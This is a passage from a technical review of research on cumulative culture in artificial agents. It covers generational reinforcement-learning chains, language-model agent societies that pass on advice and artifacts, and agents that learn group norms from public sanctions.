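### The test for accumulation

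If the fifth generation does better than the first, the chain may still have achieved nothing special, because a single agent might have done as well with five times as much practice. Cook and colleagues therefore count a chain as successful only if it passes this test:

score of generation G after T steps > score of a lone agent after G × T steps

If five generations train for 100,000 steps each, an agent in the fifth generation has only 100,000 steps of its own experience, but it must outscore an agent that has practised alone for 500,000. Sasaki and Biro's pigeon experiment made a similar comparison.

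An ideal lone learner could match such a chain of generations, because it would forget nothing and keep exploring while there was something left to find. So a chain can do better only if learning over one long lifetime fails in some way, for example because the agent settles too early on a mediocre strategy.

The test also counts only one agent's steps per generation. In the experiments, each generation had three to eight agents learning in parallel, and newcomers could watch the best of them or all of them. A chain therefore drew on more than G × T steps of experience.

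### Three tasks with room for improvement

In Memory Sequence, an agent has to predict a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, one at a time, earning +1 for each correct digit and −1 for each mistake. The idea came from an experiment in which the sequence one person recalled was given to the next person to learn. In one version of the task, the sequence uses only three different digits, the agent gets four trials, and a mistake ends the trial. An agent with perfect memory that guessed sensibly would on average get only about three digits right in its fourth trial. A successor that learned those three by watching could use its own guesses on the digits that follow.

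Goal Sequence adapts Goal Cycle. An agent moves around a 7 by 7 grid, sees only the 3 by 3 tiles in front of it, and must visit three types of goal in a hidden order. In Goal Cycle, an agent that has found the order can only repeat it, which leaves later generations nothing to add. Cook and colleagues replaced the loop with a non-repeating sequence, so an agent can always learn more of it.

The third task is the Travelling Salesperson problem, in which an agent must visit every city by a short route. Here the agent cannot see the positions of some or all of the cities. It earns more for a short hop:

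reward = (√2 − distance to the next city) / √2

The cities lie in a square with sides of length 1, so the longest possible hop is √2, which earns nothing. The agent loses a point and the trial ends if it chooses a city it has already visited.

### In-context accumulation

Cook and colleagues passed learning from one generation of agents to the next in two ways. In the first, in-context accumulation, the weights stay frozen and each generation stores what it learns in memory.

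The agent first needs to learn how to learn from others. It trains on many different sequences or maps, with several trials on each, and its memory carries over from one trial to the next. It trains beside an oracle, an expert that sees the complete state of the world, while the agent sees only part of it. The team corrupts the oracle's information so that it still acts purposefully but sometimes pursues the wrong thing.

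At each step, the agent can see the oracle with probability

p = 1 − k / (K − 1)

where K is the number of trials and k counts them from 0. With four trials, p is 1, then 2/3, then 1/3, then 0. Like expert dropout in GoalCycle3D, this gives the agent a reason to remember what it saw. It also means that the agent can perform alone by the last trial, which it must do to serve as a demonstrator itself.

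The team then freezes the weights, removes the oracle and presents a new sequence or map. The first generation of agents and the companion they watch all start with empty memories. The program saves each agent's memory at the start of its last trial, then picks the agent that scored best in that trial. Each member of the next generation starts with an empty memory and plays beside a copy of that best agent. The program restores the copy's saved memory at the start of every trial, so the newcomer sees its predecessor repeat its final performance, at first all the time and then less and less. The newcomer's own last trial becomes the demonstration for the generation after it.

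Every generation has the same weights, so if the fifth does better than the first on the same sequence, the improvement must have come from what the agents saw others do. Training with the oracle, however, built the readiness to learn from a companion into those weights.

### In-weights accumulation

In the second method, in-weights accumulation, a lifetime is a whole training run. Each agent starts with random weights and trains for T steps in a world that also contains the previous generation, whose weights are frozen. The chance of seeing the older agents falls in the same way as before, but over the course of training:

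p = 1 − t / (T − 1)

Here t counts the training steps from 0. A newcomer always sees its predecessors at the beginning, about half the time midway through, and never at the end. The first generation trains beside untrained networks. There is no oracle, and in the basic version the newcomer receives none of its predecessors' weights. Its objective has no term for copying its predecessors.

Unlike Ndousse and colleagues, Cook and colleagues needed no auxiliary loss, probably in large part because of their tasks. The first two tasks reward each correct choice, so an agent soon finds out whether copying helped. In Goal Sequence, the grid is small enough that a companion is seldom far away.

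Cook and colleagues compare in-context accumulation to passing on knowledge and in-weights accumulation to passing on skills. Agents in an in-context chain face a sequence or map that none of them met in training. Agents in an in-weights chain work on the same digit sequence, goal order or set of cities throughout, and only the positions of the goals in Goal Sequence change between episodes. Their success therefore doesn't show that they could solve other problems.

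### Results against a single lifetime

Averaged over ten runs, accumulating agents did better than single-lifetime agents on all three tasks. In the in-context tests, some single-lifetime agents trained on episodes as long as one generation, and others on episodes as long as all the generations combined. The accumulating agents beat both groups in Memory Sequence, and also beat the noisy oracles that had taught them. They did significantly better in Goal Sequence too, although their performance usually dropped slightly in the last trial or two, when they were mostly or entirely alone. They could recall most of what they had seen but still relied on the demonstrator.

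The in-context result for the salesperson task is harder to interpret. The chains improved well beyond the lone agent trained on short episodes. The agent trained on long episodes, which matched the chain's total experience, made hardly any progress in training, so the team left it out of the comparison. Beating an agent that failed to learn satisfies the test, but it is weak evidence of how good the chain was.

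With in-weights accumulation, chains of agents soon outperformed single agents trained continuously. In Memory Sequence, agents that had learned from just one earlier generation did better than a lone agent trained for five generations' worth of steps. In Goal Sequence, the chain beat a continuous run as long as four accumulation steps. In the travelling salesperson task, the chain took two generations to overtake a single agent trained for five generations' worth of steps, but later generations added much less. Cook and colleagues illustrate the improvement with one set of cities, for which the route length fell from 20.6 in generation 0 to 17.4 in generation 4 and 13.1 in generation 7, though the typical improvement may differ.

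The team attributes the lone agents' poor performance in Memory Sequence to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to fit its early experiences too closely and then adapt badly to later ones. A new agent with random weights starts without this problem because it has no earlier experiences. But a fresh start cannot fully explain why later generations do better, since the first generation also starts fresh and trains for just as long. Later generations differ only in having better predecessors to watch.

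A common remedy for primacy bias is to reset part of the network during training. Resetting the last two layers of a lone agent's policy network improved its results, and combining resets with accumulation worked better than either alone. In the combined version, the second generation starts from new weights so that it can learn to learn from others, and resetting begins after that. Later generations therefore seem to inherit most of a trained network directly. If so, we cannot attribute the extra gain to copying alone.

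Later work on single agents has found limits to resetting. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that resets alone do not fully remove primacy bias. *AltNet* (2025) notes that nobody knows exactly why networks lose their ability to adapt, and that performance can drop sharply after a full reset because an untrained network is then choosing the actions. A newcomer in a chain also acts badly at first, but its predecessor keeps the old skill and continues to demonstrate it.

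### Why experts can be too accurate

In Memory Sequence, Cook and colleagues varied the oracle's accuracy during training and then measured how well the agents accumulated afterwards. Agents trained with very accurate oracles accumulated less than those trained with moderately noisy ones. If the oracles were too random, the agents did not learn to use earlier generations effectively.

This is the opposite of the usual finding in imitation learning, where better demonstrations produce better learners. The difference comes from what the agent has to do after training. If an oracle always gives the right digit, an agent can get nearly all the available reward by copying the oracle when it is visible and recalling its digits otherwise. Trying other digits while the oracle is visible only loses reward, so training discourages it. At test time, the agent watches a predecessor that knows perhaps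 three digits and then guesses. An agent that has learned only to copy will copy the guesses as faithfully as the three correct digits.

A noisy oracle sometimes leads the agent into a mistake that loses it a point, so the agent does better if it compares the oracle's actions with its own rewards and departs from them when the two disagree. When the oracle is close to random, copying it works no better than guessing. Training then gives the agent no reason to watch the oracle, and each generation has to start from the beginning.

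The best level of noise depends on the task. In Goal Sequence, more accurate but still imperfect oracles gave the best results. The team thinks this is because the agent must find and follow another agent, which is hard to learn unless it is reliably rewarded.

The DeepMind team expected that unreliable experts would teach an agent when to trust a demonstrator, but did not test this. The results with noisy oracles also give the idea some support, since agents that trained with the oracles went on to surpass them.

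Other research is consistent with this. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes learners that only imitate as limited by the quality of their demonstrations. A chain of such learners could at best maintain its performance, and in practice it would lose a little with each imperfect copy. According to *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), a great deal of social learning is typically beneficial in models, provided that enough individual learning and exploration remains in the population.

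### What the experimenters supplied

Cook and colleagues describe the accumulation as emergent because the agents earned reward only for their own success. But the researchers supplied several parts of the process. The most important in the in-context version was the oracle, which had access to the hidden answers. Without it, the agents would have had no knowledgeable companion to learn from in training. The in-weights version shows that a chain of generations can start without an oracle, at least when every generation works on the same problem.

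The experimenters also helped the agents choose whom to copy, which people have to work out for themselves. In Goal Sequence, the program showed newcomers only the best agent of each generation. In Memory Sequence, newcomers saw the whole previous generation, but in the in-context version the program listed that generation's members in order of performance, so an agent could learn to attend to the first place on the list without judging who performed well.

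The in-weights version of Memory Sequence came closest to letting the newcomer choose freely whom to copy. A predecessor's place on the list gives no information to a network with random weights, so the newcomer had to learn from its own rewards which of the five to copy. It had the whole training run to do this, and the predecessors never changed. A newcomer to a real group has much less time to compare people, and their skills and habits are still changing.

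The experimenters also fixed in advance when a newcomer should watch others, when it should work alone, and when each generation ended. They suggest that future agents could learn when to rely on others, instead of following a schedule in which the chance of seeing them decreases linearly.

### What an unaided chain would have to learn

To learn from others unaided, agents would first have to discover that others are worth watching. Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026), in *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, tested whether evolution would lead agents to do this. Their agents searched a flat field for food and avoided poison. Each carried a beacon whose brightness showed how much energy it had, so others could see who was doing well. The agents' networks evolved over 120 generations in each of 20,000 runs, and the agents could not learn during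 their lives.

Agents that could see food did best without information about others and succeeded less often with it. Agents that could see only the others almost never reached the target, and in 50 further runs of 1,000 generations none did. This was because the task had a very easy solution, heading for the nearest item. Around a tenth of the successful runs with food information succeeded in the first generation, before any evolution. Charterton and colleagues conclude that the use of social information is unlikely to emerge where something simpler works, which may also have been the problem in Craftax.

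Agents would also have to choose whom to learn from. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), people made this choice over five generations, and some groups had machine players in their first generation. In those groups, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine, and by the last generation everyone's learning traced back to one. Most of these groups still had the best strategy at the end, while 14 of 15 all-human groups never found it. But in six of the groups with machines, the strategy reached the second generation and then disappeared.

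Older agents might also need a reason to help their successors. In Cook and colleagues' chains, demonstrating takes no extra effort, because the older agent simply acts. In the preprint *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026) studied a population in which agents could leave a record for newcomers to read. When an agent's skill vanished at death, a new group given only the record reached a competence of about 0.93. When each agent's skill was copied into its successor, a new group given only the record scored 0.50, no better than chance. This contrast was largely built into the setup, since the agents did not choose whether to keep records.

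Liu then made recording a trait that carried a penalty and that evolution could strengthen or weaken. Recording mostly failed to spread, even when agents' skills disappeared when they died, because new agents could relearn the task within their own lifetimes. It had an advantage at one level of difficulty but not at a neighbouring one.

Passing a practice on can also protect it. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) let agents forage for a poor wild plant or tend a richer one that weeds crowd out if it is left alone. Through individual reward, small groups learned to weed and water the richer plant when wild food was scarce and the discount factor γ was high. An episode covers 40 seasonal cycles in 1,024 steps, so a harvest one cycle away keeps about 97 per cent of its value at γ = 0.999, but only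 7 per cent at 0.9. In larger groups, cheaters ate what others had grown and farming collapsed. It became stable there only when the researchers added a way for farming to spread across generations.

Some newer systems instead specify every step of inheritance. In *Compounding Physical RSI* (2026), each generation of a simulated robot's policy attempts a set of tasks, and an automated diagnosis of its failures sets the targets for the next round of training. The next policy starts from the old one, trains on selected recordings and must outperform other candidates. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes language-model agents whose best answers enter a shared memory, and all the agents then train on it. Written advice can also carry improvements forward, as it did over ten generations of game-playing agents in *Language and Experience* (2025). These methods may well produce better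 agents, but they reveal less about whether a learner would start building on its predecessors' skills by itself.

### When a learned skill becomes an inborn one

If agents evolved instead of starting each generation with random weights, evolution might remove the need to learn. Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, examines this in a model where genes either fix a choice or leave it open for the individual to learn. An individual must get every choice right. If q choices are open and each guess is right with probability p, an attempt succeeds with probability

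P = p^q

With ten open choices and coin-flip guesses, P, the chance of getting them all right, is 1 in 1,024. If watching the previous generation raises p, the chance of getting each one right, to 0.9, P rises to about 35 per cent. Learning from others therefore greatly reduces the disadvantage of leaving choices open. But an individual born with the right choices succeeds at once. In a world that never changes, once wrong inherited choices have died out, selection favours making the remaining open choices innate, however good the demonstrators are.

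Leaving choices open pays only if the right answer can change. Suppose that in each generation, with probability ψ, one of the L choices reverses. The benefit of leaving one more choice open is then

benefit = (ψ / L) × (fitness of a learner − fitness of a failure)

which is zero when ψ is zero. The cost still has to be smaller than this benefit, and demonstrators help by reducing the cost. In Le's simulations, selection turned in favour of openness once the world changed fast enough, and social learning lowered the rate required. Without social learning, the population collapsed before it reached that point.

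In Cook and colleagues' in-weights chains, the digits stay the same from the first generation to the last. If each generation inherited genes from the one before, Le's result suggests that evolution would gradually encode the digits in those genes. The last generation would then perform the sequence by instinct, although its ancestors had learned it by watching, and an observer could not detect the change from behaviour alone.

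## Culture passed on through language and written records

In Cook and colleagues' chains, newcomers learned by watching a predecessor act. People also pass on what they know by describing it, and writing it down lets readers learn from someone they never met. Researchers have used language models to build simulated agents that share knowledge in these ways. Training on human text lets these models write and understand advice, but it also gives them a great deal of human culture before the experiment starts.

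### Advice from one player to the next

*Language and Experience* describes agents that learn simple video games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to find out by playing which ones are deadly, which ones it can push or collect, and how to win. The agent considers 20 possible sets of rules at a time, each written as a short program that it can run to simulate the game. It judges each set of rules, T, by Bayes' rule:

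P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Here E is the agent's own experience, L is the advice it has received, and P(T) favours simple sets of rules. To estimate P(E | T), the agent replays its past actions under T and counts how often the events it saw happen again. To estimate P(L | T), the researchers describe T to a pretrained language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, and calculate how likely it would be to write exactly L as advice for a future player. If the advice is to avoid yellow, rules under which yellow kills become more probable. The same language model writes the agent's own advice, based on the rules the agent finds most likely.

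In the generational test, each agent played a game for two lives and then wrote a message to the next agent, which started with only that message. The chains ran for ten generations on each of ten games. The researchers scored agents from 0 to 1 by how many levels they completed and how quickly. The first generation already mastered two games, *preconditions* and *aliens*. In the other eight, later generations scored 0.44 to 0.57 higher than the first. Agents came close to mastering some of these games by the second generation and improved more gradually in others.

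Performance sometimes fell from one generation to the next in *relational* and *plaqueAttack*. In *relational*, the player makes new objects by pushing others together, and one wrong push can block all further progress, so an agent that knew every rule could still fail within two lives. In *plaqueAttack*, a player can survive either by eliminating the attackers or by retaking damaged bases. A message describes only one of these strategies, so it can discourage later players from trying the other.

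These chains have not passed Cook and colleagues' test for accumulation, which compares a chain with a lone agent with the same total practice. Playing alone, the model typically solved all ten games within ten lives, the number that five generations have in total. The experiment shows that agents can pass on partial knowledge in words, but a single agent playing all ten lives might have done just as well.

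One mistaken message provides some of the clearest evidence that the messages influenced behaviour. In the game *avoidGeorge*, it wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the model that received it avoided green blocks for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. Nothing in the game gave these two a reason to avoid green, so the message must have caused it, just as the expert must have determined the GoalCycle3D agent's direction. This is only one case, but a rise in scores alone could not provide this kind of evidence.

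The researchers also passed advice between models and 120 human participants. Human advice raised people's scores by 0.12 and models' scores by 0.04, while advice from models raised people's scores by 0.15 and models' scores by 0.088. People often wrote advice like "orange is like terminator", which other people can use but the model had trouble interpreting.

### Notes that outlive their writers

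*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world in which language-model agents must find food to survive. Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells and lasts up to 3,000 steps, but no agent lives longer than 100 steps. An agent with enough energy can produce offspring. In the standard version, each agent sees only the current step and a short note it wrote to itself a step earlier.

Agents can also leave artifacts, which are named pieces of text that stay in the world. An agent that enters an artifact's cell can read, change, take or destroy it. The agents' weights never change, so the population can gain lasting knowledge only through what the agents write and tell each other.

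The researchers used a second language model, which they call the AI Anthropologist, to trace how artifacts descended from one another. It read the logs after each run and had no influence on the agents. For each artifact, it examined what the writer had access to at the time, including its memory, surroundings, reasoning and the artifacts that already existed. It recorded an earlier artifact as an ancestor if the writer had reused, altered or directly referred to it. The researchers kept only the links that the model rated with a confidence of at least 0.7. The depth of a lineage is the length of its longest chain of these links.

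In the standard version, the deepest lineage averaged 175 links across runs. One lineage began with notes about first meetings and offers to collaborate and led to a formal protocol for sharing energy. In a version with plentiful food and a longer memory, a larger share of the artifacts agents wrote were highly original, but the deepest lineage averaged only 102 links.

In another version, agents could write artifacts but not read them afterwards. Lineages stayed shallow because each writer could build only on its own memory and what others told it. This follows largely from the method, which counts an artifact as an ancestor only if it influenced the writer, so an artifact nobody can read will hardly ever have descendants. The condition is more useful as a check on the Anthropologist. Agents that run on the same language model tend to write similar things, so if the Anthropologist had relied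 on resemblance alone, it would have found deep lineages here too. The check is only partial, because the Anthropologist could see from the logs that the writers had seen no artifacts.

A deep lineage also does not show improvement, which Mesoudi and Thornton require for cumulative culture. Populations with unreadable artifacts lasted about 2,250 steps on average, compared with 1,670 in the standard version. The researchers suggest this is because agents had less information to deal with when the artifacts were unreadable. Some artifacts did help, such as path markers that other agents later used to navigate and gather food. But the study does not show that later generations in general lived better because of what earlier ones had written.

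### Answers that other models have checked

In *TerraLingua*, the agents' weights do not change, so the culture has to stay outside them. POLIS, the system in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, also moves culture into the weights. Its population is four small language models, each with one to four billion weights, that learn to solve reasoning problems, mainly in mathematics.

Each round begins with a variation phase, in which a generator produces problems near the models' current ability and each model tries to solve them independently. The system raises the difficulty when the models solve more than a target share. In the selection phase, a solution survives only if every other model approves it, and the models then rank the surviving solutions for qualities such as clarity. In the last phase, retention, the best solutions enter a shared memory, and each model trains on them after 1,024 checked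 solutions have accumulated.

On average across four benchmarks, POLIS raised the models' accuracy by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, with the largest gain taking one model from 37.0 to 55.9 per cent. POLIS also beat the best of six methods by which a model improves alone, by 2.9 to 6.5 points. On graduate-level science questions, however, the smallest model scored 33.7 per cent with POLIS and 40.1 per cent with one of those methods.

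The ablations show which parts mattered most:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without ranking for quality | 47.8 |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5 |
| Models before any training | 41.5 |
| Without checking by peers | 37.8 |

Without peer checking, the models ended up worse than they had started, presumably because they trained on each other's mistakes. Passing on solutions was therefore not enough to improve the models, which also needed a way to reject bad solutions.

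POLIS shows that a group can improve by sharing its work, but the same four models take part in every round, so there are no newcomers who have to learn what the group knows.

### Fitness or culture

In *Time Without Death*, Liu objects to calling a population cultural when successful agents are simply copied into the next generation, as often happens in evolutionary algorithms and in some systems where AI agents modify themselves. Liu argues that such populations accumulate fitness rather than culture, because skills stay within the copied agents and newcomers cannot acquire them.

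To separate instinct from copying, Liu tested untrained newcomers who received only the population's written record. The task was to match a hidden string of bits by making small changes. Only the newcomers' scores showed which population had anything to teach, because existing members did about equally well whether their skills were copied at death (0.93) or lost (0.92).

The chains in *Language and Experience* come close to applying this probe in every generation, because each new agent receives only a message and has to play using it. In *TerraLingua*, offspring inherit a slightly altered copy of their parent's personality but none of its knowledge. A researcher could apply the probe there by giving one population's artifacts to a new population and comparing that population with one that starts without any. For POLIS, the test would be to give the shared memory to a fresh model without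 training it. The ablations suggest that such a model would gain less than the originals did, since removing the training reduced accuracy more than removing the memory did.

Liu's probe can also fail to detect culture, because it gives newcomers only the written record. Cook and colleagues' agents left no written record, yet skill passed from one generation to the next. A fair probe would also let newcomers watch experienced agents for a while.

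Liu also compared the simulations with human family trees. In simulations with perfect copying, the correlation between a parent's and a child's status was about 1.0. Among European nobles it was about 0.39, and between mathematicians and their doctoral students about 0.05. The simulated correlation fell to the human range only when nearly every death destroyed the agent's skill, leaving successors to learn from the record. Liu considers this consistent with the argument but not proof of it, because marriage, inheritance law and the economy also shape real family trees.

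### Agents that have already absorbed human culture

If the child in the village is a pretrained language model, it might help the sick without a care drive and without ever seeing the adults help. Its training text contains many accounts of people nursing the sick, advice on how to do it, and praise for those who do. In Goal Cycle, researchers could train the same agent without experts and see that it stopped after one goal. They can't make the same comparison with a pretrained model, because removing human culture from its training would also remove its ability to use language.

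Agents with the same training may produce the same norms independently, so it is hard to show that a norm passed from one agent to another. In one run of *TerraLingua*, an agent had created a "collaboration wiki" with instructions for contributors by step 30, and it can hardly have invented the idea of a wiki in that time. The Anthropologist can record that later artifacts refer to an earlier one, but not how much of the later artifacts the agents would have produced anyway. It also found the most norms per community in the version where agents could not read each other's artifacts. *TerraLingua* concludes that agents spread these norms by talking, but their shared training may also explain them.

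Built-in drives are just as difficult to isolate. Agents in *TerraLingua* shared energy in every version and were rarely aggressive, which the researchers attribute to developers training language models to be cooperative. To counteract this, they gave each agent scores between −1 and 1 for traits such as honesty and dominance. A high dominance score works like a built-in drive, but only because the model has learned from human text how dominant people behave. Even without the scores, the agent has the inclinations its training gave it.

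The model may also recognise the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that training text includes descriptions of well-known psychology experiments and their results. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for example, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. A language model that does the same might be yielding to the group or reproducing a result from its training text.

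### Removing the labels and inventing the norms

Liu tested for recognition with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When players know which round is the last, they have a reason to defect near the end. A language model did this strongly, with an effect of 0.89, compared with 0.16 for a reinforcement learning agent that had never read any text. Liu then removed the game's name and gave the actions neutral labels, and the effect fell to zero. This suggests that the model had been following a pattern it recognized. However, Liu ran each version only three times, and the model might have understood the relabelled game less well.

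*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* uses a similar control, comparing the textbook version of an experiment with one that has the same structure but invented content. It tests single agents, some of them among scripted companions, so its results do not cover whole societies. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) extends such checks to interacting groups and compares the groups' behaviour with published human results. One of its controls overturned the study's explanation for the agents' behaviour.

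*Language and Experience* includes a simpler check, in which the language model played the games by itself and could reason and take notes. It never solved more than one level of any game and often solved none, and human advice did not help it significantly. What it had read about games was therefore not enough to play these well. The full agent still relied on the model's knowledge of English to interpret the messages, so this check does not rule out the influence of pretraining.

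Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tried to rule out prior knowledge by writing 48 arbitrary norms that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer model joined two others that already followed a norm and were discussing difficult exam questions. If the newcomer followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, they replied only "No response."

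Newcomers that had only a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to pick up the norm, even when they used a much stronger language model. They did better with a component that studied the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's messages to match, but success varied widely between norms. In a further test, the group also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using the word "velmish". The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real norm best also copied the most habits. Penalising the unnecessary copying did not stop it.

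A newcomer that writes the invented word "brimble" almost certainly got it from the group. Invented words therefore provide the missing baseline, since a newcomer would almost never produce them without transmission. Other norms in the set are weaker evidence. One requires answers of more than 400 words, which a model that tends to write long answers might meet by accident. The design also doesn't remove what the models learned in training about imitating a writing style.

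Invented content is much less useful for studying drives. A researcher can invent a word that no model has seen, but not a new kind of kindness, because a model that can recognise an act as kind has already learned a great deal about such acts from its training text.

Another approach is to look for changes during the experiment. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had 12 agents play 20 rounds of a game in groups of four. Each agent received 10 units per round and could contribute some to a common pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. An agent gets back only 0.4 of each unit it contributes, so it earns most by contributing nothing. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what others typically contributed and what one ought to contribute.

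When the agents could discuss their plans, the standard deviation of their answers about typical payments fell from 0.85 in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. Without discussion it fell only from 0.74 to 0.32. The agents must have reached this agreement during the game, since they did not agree at the start, but their idea of a fair payment may still have come from training. The answers became part of what each agent saw in later rounds, and asking the questions raised payments by 0.58 to 1.39 units, depending on the model.

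Researchers can also avoid pretrained models. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes populations of neural agents that develop their own signals without training on human language. Each agent both sends and interprets signals, and no central process teaches them a shared code. Their conventions cannot have come from human text. But these agents have no words for illness or sharing, so a researcher would first have to give them a world where they need to communicate about such things.

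## Learning a group's norms from its punishments

Agents can show one another what their group forbids by punishing it, even without a shared language. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues gave agents a built-in motive to punish whatever their group punishes, but did not specify what that was. The agents had to learn it from each other, and different groups settled on different norms.

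### A motive to punish as the group does

Agents in this study punish each other by zapping with a short-range beam. When another agent is within range, firing counts as disapproval and holding back counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all such moments, wherever they happened, showing what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to gossip, or to a database in which self-driving cars log every honk.

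Each agent uses the records to train a classifier, a network of its own that looks at a scene c and estimates the probability Ψ(c) that the group would punish the agent in it. Training reduces the loss

loss = −z × log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) × log(1 − Ψ(c))

where z is 1 if the observer fired and 0 if it did not. If it fired and the classifier had given this a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the classifier had said 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

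With only a classifier, an agent could know exactly what its group punishes and never punish anyone. The motive comes from a term that the designers added to the reward:

- +α, if the agent zaps someone and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β, if the agent zaps someone and Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- 0, if the agent does not zap

This term doesn't reward an agent for obeying the norm. Agents learn to obey to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. Another zap while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the agent and removes it from the game for 25 steps. Byrnes, by contrast, explains norm-following by a desire to be liked.

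The village child's care drive is directed at other people's distress. In this study, the designers supply a drive but leave its object for the group to determine.

### A berry field and a polluted river

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games where a group does well only if its members all do the same kind of work. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field where red, green and blue berries grow, and they can replant a berry in another colour. Each agent gets 2 points for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. Half prefer red, half prefer green, and none prefer blue. The more berries of one colour there are, the faster that colour grows, so the group should plant a single colour, but every agent would rather eat than plant.

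Under the game's growth rule, a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mix. If an even mix produces one unit of berries and the agents share them out as well as possible, the harvest is worth about 1.7 points. An all-blue field produces three units, worth 3 points in total, and an all-red field is worth about 4.5. Leaving aside the work of planting, a group that settles on the worst colour can therefore still do better than a group that settles on none.

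In the other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow well only if the agents clear much more of one kind of pollution than of the other. If an agent starts cleaning, others may not join in, and once others are cleaning, it earns more points by stopping to eat.

The designers made the agents' work visible by giving each agent the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and turning it grey if it keeps eating without working. The classifier depends on such a cue because it sees only a single image. In the berry game, agents at first learned to keep recolouring berries just to avoid looking like free-riders. The designers then changed the rules so that agents turned grey less often as one colour took over.

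### When the norm helped and when it did not

The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm but had no motive to punish with the group. Groups with the motive came closer than the baseline to planting a single crop, with the most common colour covering more than half the field on average, and they earned more in total. In the cleaning game, they concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more. These totals include the losses from punishment but leave out the built-in reward for punishing with the group.

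The groups with the motive zapped about as often as the baseline in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped. In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues estimated how much more likely an agent was to be zapped if it was grey, or had the second most common colour, than if it had the dominant one. The larger these differences are, the more easily an agent can learn which work will keep it from being zapped.

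The norms began more or less by accident. Untrained agents act at random, and later they also zap rivals to get at food. If they happen to zap green agents slightly more often than others, the classifiers learn this pattern, the built-in reward then favours zapping green agents, and the pattern strengthens. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. In some of the 20 runs, it led the group to blue berries. Results varied a good deal between runs, and in the berry game one run returned to free-riding late in training.

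The team also had to stop training the classifiers after a fixed number of steps. When training continued in the cleaning game, the group's total reward rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that agents were still zapping cleaners by accident while free-riding was disappearing, so the classifiers learned to classify cleaning as punishable. Another is that a classifier forgets an offence once nobody commits it, and the offence returns.

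In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than the baseline but worse than agents with the full record. Setting α and β both to 0.9, instead of 1 and 2, lowered the reward slightly. With these values, an agent could gain overall from an unjustified zap if the zap got it an apple.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

In these games the groups produced their own norms. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) instead fixed the norms in advance to study how agents learn to enforce and obey them (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*).

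Eight agents at a time forage in a world with plenty of berries, each worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, every further berry is worth only 1 point to it. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is unlikely to work out which one caused the drop.

The experimenters can make a berry taboo. An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes marked, which means that it changes colour in the eyes of the others but not in its own. The others can punish it with a beam, with these effects on their points:

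| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Punishment always reduces the group's total reward, but an individual gains by punishing a marked agent. An agent gains 4 points by eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if punished, so eating the berry stops being worthwhile once punishment follows more than about one time in nine.

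Köster and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents under three sets of rules. Five populations had no taboo, fifteen had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and another fifteen had a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. They call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule" and compare it to human rules about hairstyles or rude gestures.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only when it was taboo, and they then earned more than agents with no taboo, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Adding the silly rule as a second taboo improved results further, but only in the middle of training. When the team divided training into ten stages, populations with two taboos earned significantly more than those with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. The experiment therefore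 doesn't show that a mature society gains from silly rules.

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to the order in which agents learn. They first stop punishing unmarked agents, then get better at catching marked ones, and only then begin to avoid taboo berries. Catching an offender takes the same skills whichever berry it ate, whereas avoiding a berry requires knowing which one is forbidden. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, so agents get more practice at punishing. Punishment then follows offences more quickly and reliably, which makes it easier to learn what to avoid.

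To check this, the team took agents from different stages of training, froze their weights and put each in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and attacked a marked player sooner. Among populations with one taboo, the more readily a population punished marked players early in training, the less it was drawn to the poisonous berry later (r = −0.86). With two taboos the correlation was weaker (r = −0.46) and not statistically significant, possibly because all these populations punished a lot.

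The evidence fits the explanation that the second taboo improved enforcement by giving agents more practice at punishing. But the second taboo also meant that agents were punished more often, which could have taught them to be careful even if enforcement didn't improve. Adding marked dummies for agents to practise punishing would separate the two effects, because no agent would be punished during that practice.

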